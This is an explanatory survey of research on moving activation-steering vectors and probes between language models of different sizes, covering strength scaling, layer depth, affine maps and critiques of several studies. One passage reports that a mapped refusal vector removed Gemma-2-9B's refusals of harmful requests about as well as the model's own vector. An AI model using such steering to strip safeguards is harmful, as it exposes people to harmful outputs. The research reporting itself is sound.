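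Most comparisons of model size repeat the same method on each model instead of copying a vector or probe from one model to another. Raj, for example, gave four models the same questions but built new CAA vectors and chose a new layer and strength for each. Wu and Wei's formulas likewise predict the error of a new probe trained on the next model. Repeating the method takes more work than copying, because every model needs its own activations and tuning.

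### Why the same strength gives a different push

Suppose two models each have a steering vector of length 10, but activations have length 50 in the first model and 200 in the second. At a strength of 1, the added vector is 20% as long as the activation in the first model but only 5% as long in the second. The second model needs a strength of 4 to reach 20%.

Real models differ by similar factors. In the Qwen3 family, Wu and colleagues found that the steering vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear trend across sizes. A strength of 1 therefore pushes one Qwen3 model more than twice as hard as another, relative to the length of its activation. When they used the same layer and strength for every size, the steering effect appeared to grow steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of three things: the units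 of strength, the measure of success, or the use of a single layer and strength for all models.

Differences between model families can be larger. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that activation vectors in GPT-J and Pythia are 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama at matching layers. Activations also grow with depth, by a factor of 3.1 to 8.8 over the five layers measured in each model. Moving a steering vector to a later layer therefore makes it smaller relative to the activations, even within one model.

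Probe thresholds have the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among examples with the same label. The average variance per entry was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B (a standard deviation of about 0.1) and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B (a standard deviation of 63 to 84). A raw score that is extreme in Llama would therefore be ordinary in Gemma.

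### Strength relative to the activation

The usual remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Raj calculates

η = |α| · (length of v) / r

where r is the average length of an activation at the steered layer. Other researchers use each token's own length instead, and add c‖h‖u, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, u is a steering direction of length 1 and c is the chosen fraction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adopts this version because a single raw strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

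The two versions should usually give similar results. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the lengths of last-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of only 2 to 8% of their mean from layer 3 onwards.

Steering strengths that look very different can be similar relative to the length of the activation. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered a Qwen model at a raw strength of 60 and a Llama model at a strength of 2, but both pushes were about 14% of the activation's length and had the same qualitative effects. The Qwen model's activations had a length of 430 instead of about 50, which the paper attributes to storing each parameter in 4 bits. That is a surprisingly large change, since 4-bit storage is meant to approximate the original parameters.

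But equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect. Wu and colleagues got their erratic pass rates with a fixed layer and a push that was always as long as the activation itself. Sadeghi and Becker set their standard push at 10% of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen, but at 1% in Gemma, because Gemma's activations are so long.

One possible reason is that much of an activation's length comes from a part that hardly changes between inputs. If every activation shares a component of length 1,000, and a concept moves it by only 10, a push of 10% of the activation's length is ten times the natural difference. Measuring the push relative to the length of the natural difference would avoid this problem. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) does this for a model that processes both images and text. At the steered layers, the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the differences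 between threatening and neutral scenes had lengths of 33 to 59. One unit of strength would have been about seven times as large if it had been based on the activation's length.

Models of different sizes may also tolerate the same relative push differently. A push perpendicular to an activation and 20% as long turns the activation by about 11 degrees, whatever the model's width. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that large turns raised perplexity more in its 70-billion-parameter model than in its smaller ones. Even a relative strength copied from a small model could therefore do too much damage in a large one.

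Sadeghi and Becker measure how much each push changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, then compare directions at the same amount of change instead of relying on length alone. This is closer to what a user cares about, though pushes that change predictions equally on neutral text may not do equal damage on a particular task.

### Relative depth

Layer numbers need a similar adjustment, since layer 20 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B but only about halfway through Gemma-2-9B. In the Qwen3 experiments, a search on separate concepts gave a relative depth of about 0.8 at every size, so someone who had tuned the smallest model could have reused that depth for the others.

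The same relative depth may not suit another task, however. Steering towards refusal worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4 in Llama 2, and the best layer for probing evaluation awareness moved from late to early as Qwen 2.5 models grew. Relative depth is a sensible place to start searching for the best layer, but the search is still necessary.

### Why equal width is not enough

Two models of different widths can't share a vector directly, and even when the widths match, the entries may have different meanings. In the toy model of sentiment, the steering vector was (3, 4). Suppose a second model has the same width but stores everything rotated by a quarter turn, so that positive sentiment points along (−0.8, 0.6). Adding (3, 4) changes sentiment in the second model by

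3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0

and instead changes whatever the second model stores along (0.6, 0.8). Training two models separately gives them no reason to use the same coordinates.

Tandon (2025), in *Can Abstract Concepts from LLM Improve SLM Performance?*, compared vectors from Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, which both have a width of 5,120, and found negligible correlation at every layer. Tandon concludes that the main direction for a concept is specific to an architecture, but the correlation would also be negligible if the two models had identical concepts in different coordinates.

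Copying vectors can partly work between models that share an ancestor. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors trained to improve reasoning between the base, chat and mathematics versions of the same Qwen2.5 model. In one base model, vectors from the chat version gave 38% of the gain from the model's own vectors, and those from the mathematics version gave 32%. Further training had evidently preserved enough of the original coordinates for the vectors to help.

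### Fitting a map between two models

To move a vector between models of different widths, researchers run the same text through both and fit a map from one set of activations to the other:

h_large ≈ M·h_small + b

This is an affine map, which multiplies a short vector by a matrix M to get a longer one, then adds a constant offset b. Fitting it requires no labels for the concept.

Suppose activations have two entries in one model and three in the other, and the map turns (x, y) into (x + 5, y + 5, x + y + 5). An activation of (1, 1) becomes (6, 6, 7), and one of (4, 5) becomes (9, 10, 14). The difference between the two activations is (3, 4) before mapping and (3, 4, 7) after. The offset of 5 cancels in the subtraction, so we need only M to map a steering vector.

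A probe reads activations instead of changing them, so transferring it requires a different calculation. Researchers can use a small model's probe on a large model by mapping each of the large model's activations down to the small model's width and applying the probe to the result. Together, these steps are equivalent to a single probe on the large model.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested such maps on pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They first ran text through the early layers of the small model, mapped the activations into the large model, and ran its later layers. None of these hybrids predicted text better than the small model alone. The Gemma 2 hybrid had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 2.36 for the 9-billion-parameter model. The maps therefore lose a good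 deal of information.

A single direction can still work despite this loss. A probe moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. When vectors for answering in various European languages were moved between the two sizes of Gemma 2, some worked about as well as the receiving model's own, while others hardly worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

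Width partly limits transfer because vectors mapped from Gemma-2-2B can span at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the 9-billion-parameter model. A concept that the large model stores mainly in the remaining dimensions won't transfer well. Chen and colleagues suspect that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, whereas features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

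### Steering Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that affine maps should work between any two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They fitted maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens and tested whether the mapped vectors behaved like vectors made in the larger model.

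The clearest test was of refusal, using vectors built from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests. The chat model was steered while it answered harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 rated whether each answer was harmless. Over a range of strengths, the mapped vector reduced harmless answers about as much as the larger model's own vector. Each point is an average over only 15 answers, so the test could miss a moderate difference between the two vectors.

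Bello and colleagues also used 13 multiple-choice tasks, including narcissism and a preference for immediate rewards. They steered the larger model with each kind of vector and compared the logit differences on the same questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that humans aren't watching.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The same model answers the same questions in both conditions, so its logit differences would be highly correlated even if neither vector had any effect, and at a steering strength of zero the correlation is exactly 1. Better tests would be to correlate the changes caused by steering, or to compare the mapped vector with a random one.

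Two details of the method make the result harder to interpret. The formula for mapping a steering vector includes the offset b, which should cancel out. If left in, it would add the same vector to every behaviour's steering vector. Both models were also steered at layer 20, which is at a very different relative depth in each. The success on refusal suggests that a map can work without closely matched depths, though a closer match might have worked better.

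### One direction in models up to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested transfer over a much wider range of sizes. Vitenko wanted to shorten the written reasoning of Qwen3 models, which often check their work repeatedly, and trained an explainer for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. One part describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description.

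Vitenko made a steering vector from one solution with 35 points where the model was about to doubt itself. At each point, Vitenko edited the end of the explanation to predict that the model would continue the solution. The vector is the average, over all 35 points, of the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited explanation and those rebuilt from the original. Vitenko applied the vector only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning.

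For each larger model, Vitenko fitted an affine map on about 47,000 pairs of activations and steered at a relative depth of about 0.7. Tests on 400 mathematics questions and 128 harder competition problems gave these results:

| Parameters | Strength, relative to activation | Tokens saved, 400 questions | Change in accuracy, 400 questions | Change in accuracy, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
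| 1.7 billion (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8 billion | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction shortened answers at every model size. Random directions from the small model, transferred through the same maps, made the larger models' answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer, so neither the maps nor the strength of the intervention explains the shorter answers.

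Vitenko tuned the strength for each larger model on separate questions. Among strengths that met limits on lost accuracy and unfinished answers, Vitenko chose the one whose savings came closest to the small model's. The savings should therefore be similar by design, so they don't show that the vector is equally powerful in every model. Even relative strength didn't transfer, since the strength chosen for the largest model was twice that for the two middle ones. At a strength of 2, the largest model reached the length limit in 39% of its answers.

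Steering lowered the accuracy of all three larger models on the competition problems, which were harder for them than the 400 questions. Their accuracy on the 400 questions changed little, but they already solved 98 to 99% of those, so the small changes don't show that larger models reason just as well under steering. The mapped vector seems to have kept its side effect as well as its intended effect.

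A simpler vector in the same study gives the best estimate of how much the mapping itself loses. Vitenko built it by subtracting the average activations before "Wait" from those before ordinary paragraphs. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this vector reduced token use by 26.7% when built in that model and by 22.0% when mapped from the small one, so the mapped version kept about 82% of the effect. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the mapped version exceeded the limit on lost accuracy at every strength tested. The explainer-based vector reduced token use by 31.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model, more than either version of the simpler vector, so how a vector is built can matter more than which model it comes from.

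Vitenko also tried to read larger models through the small model's explainer, which worked much less well. Activations rebuilt from its explanations captured 0.334 of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 in the 30-billion one, compared with 0.632 in the small model. Most of the loss came from putting the activations into words. Mapping activations down to the small model and back, without any text, kept 0.584 of the variance for the 8-billion model and 0.686 for the 30-billion one.

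The explanations also contained little information about what was particular to the larger model. Vitenko chose points where the small and large models were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The differences between their explanations correlated only weakly with this gap (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). A user could therefore mistake a plausible account of the text for an account of the larger model's reasoning.

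### Do probes transfer better than steering vectors?

Steering needs the map to preserve only one useful direction, whereas the explainer is meant to recover the whole activation. A probe also needs only one direction, so it is a fairer comparison with steering. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment both ways between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts.

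The moved probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a moved probe that keeps 85% of the amount above 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.90. Moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases.

Part of this gap comes from using AUROC, which can't rise above 1 and so makes differences between very good probes look small. On the separation scale d′, the moved probes kept 65 to 79%, but they still did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones, which may have weakened the moved steering vectors.

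These three models come from different families and are similar in size, so the results provide little evidence about whether transfer gets worse as the gap in size grows. Researchers could test this by mapping one small model's vector into several larger models and comparing it with each larger model's own vector when both cause the same level of side effects. Vitenko's comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model is only a partial test, because it covers one task and tunes each vector separately.

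### From larger models to smaller ones

Tandon instead transferred concepts from larger models to smaller ones, hoping to improve the smaller models' reasoning. The vectors came from Phi-4, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, and the receiving models had 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. Tandon applied the vector from each layer to the layer with the same number, so a vector from halfway through Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers was applied three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B's 32. Tandon used a separate set of questions to choose the best of 19 strengths for each pair.

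Accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test did not improve consistently, although Tandon reports that it did. Of the 63 combinations of source, receiving model and test, accuracy rose in 36, fell in 24 and stayed the same in three. The average gain was less than 0.1 percentage points, all of it due to a single result, a rise from 6.1% to 11.1% for Qwen3-0.6B.

Even that rise is hard to interpret, because scores varied widely without steering. On the same test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.7%, 16.7% and 19.9% in three unsteered runs, a difference Tandon attributes mostly to different machines. Most of the steering strengths chosen for one mathematics test were also below 0.1. If the vectors had length 1, as principal components normally do, many of the changes from steering would have been tiny compared with the activations.

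A second method, which had the model answer each question at all 19 strengths and took its most common answer, gave larger gains of 7 to 15% for Qwen3-0.6B. But a vote over many attempts often beats a single attempt even without steering. Repeating the search and vote with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the gain depends on the larger model's concepts. Without that control, the results show only that some weak steering does little harm and that voting can help.

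The paper also describes no step for changing a vector's width, although Mistral-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries and Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are the only pair with equal widths, and Llama's accuracy fell on all three tests, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Adding a vector in the wrong coordinates would be expected to lower accuracy, but the mismatched layers or ordinary variation between runs could also explain the drop.
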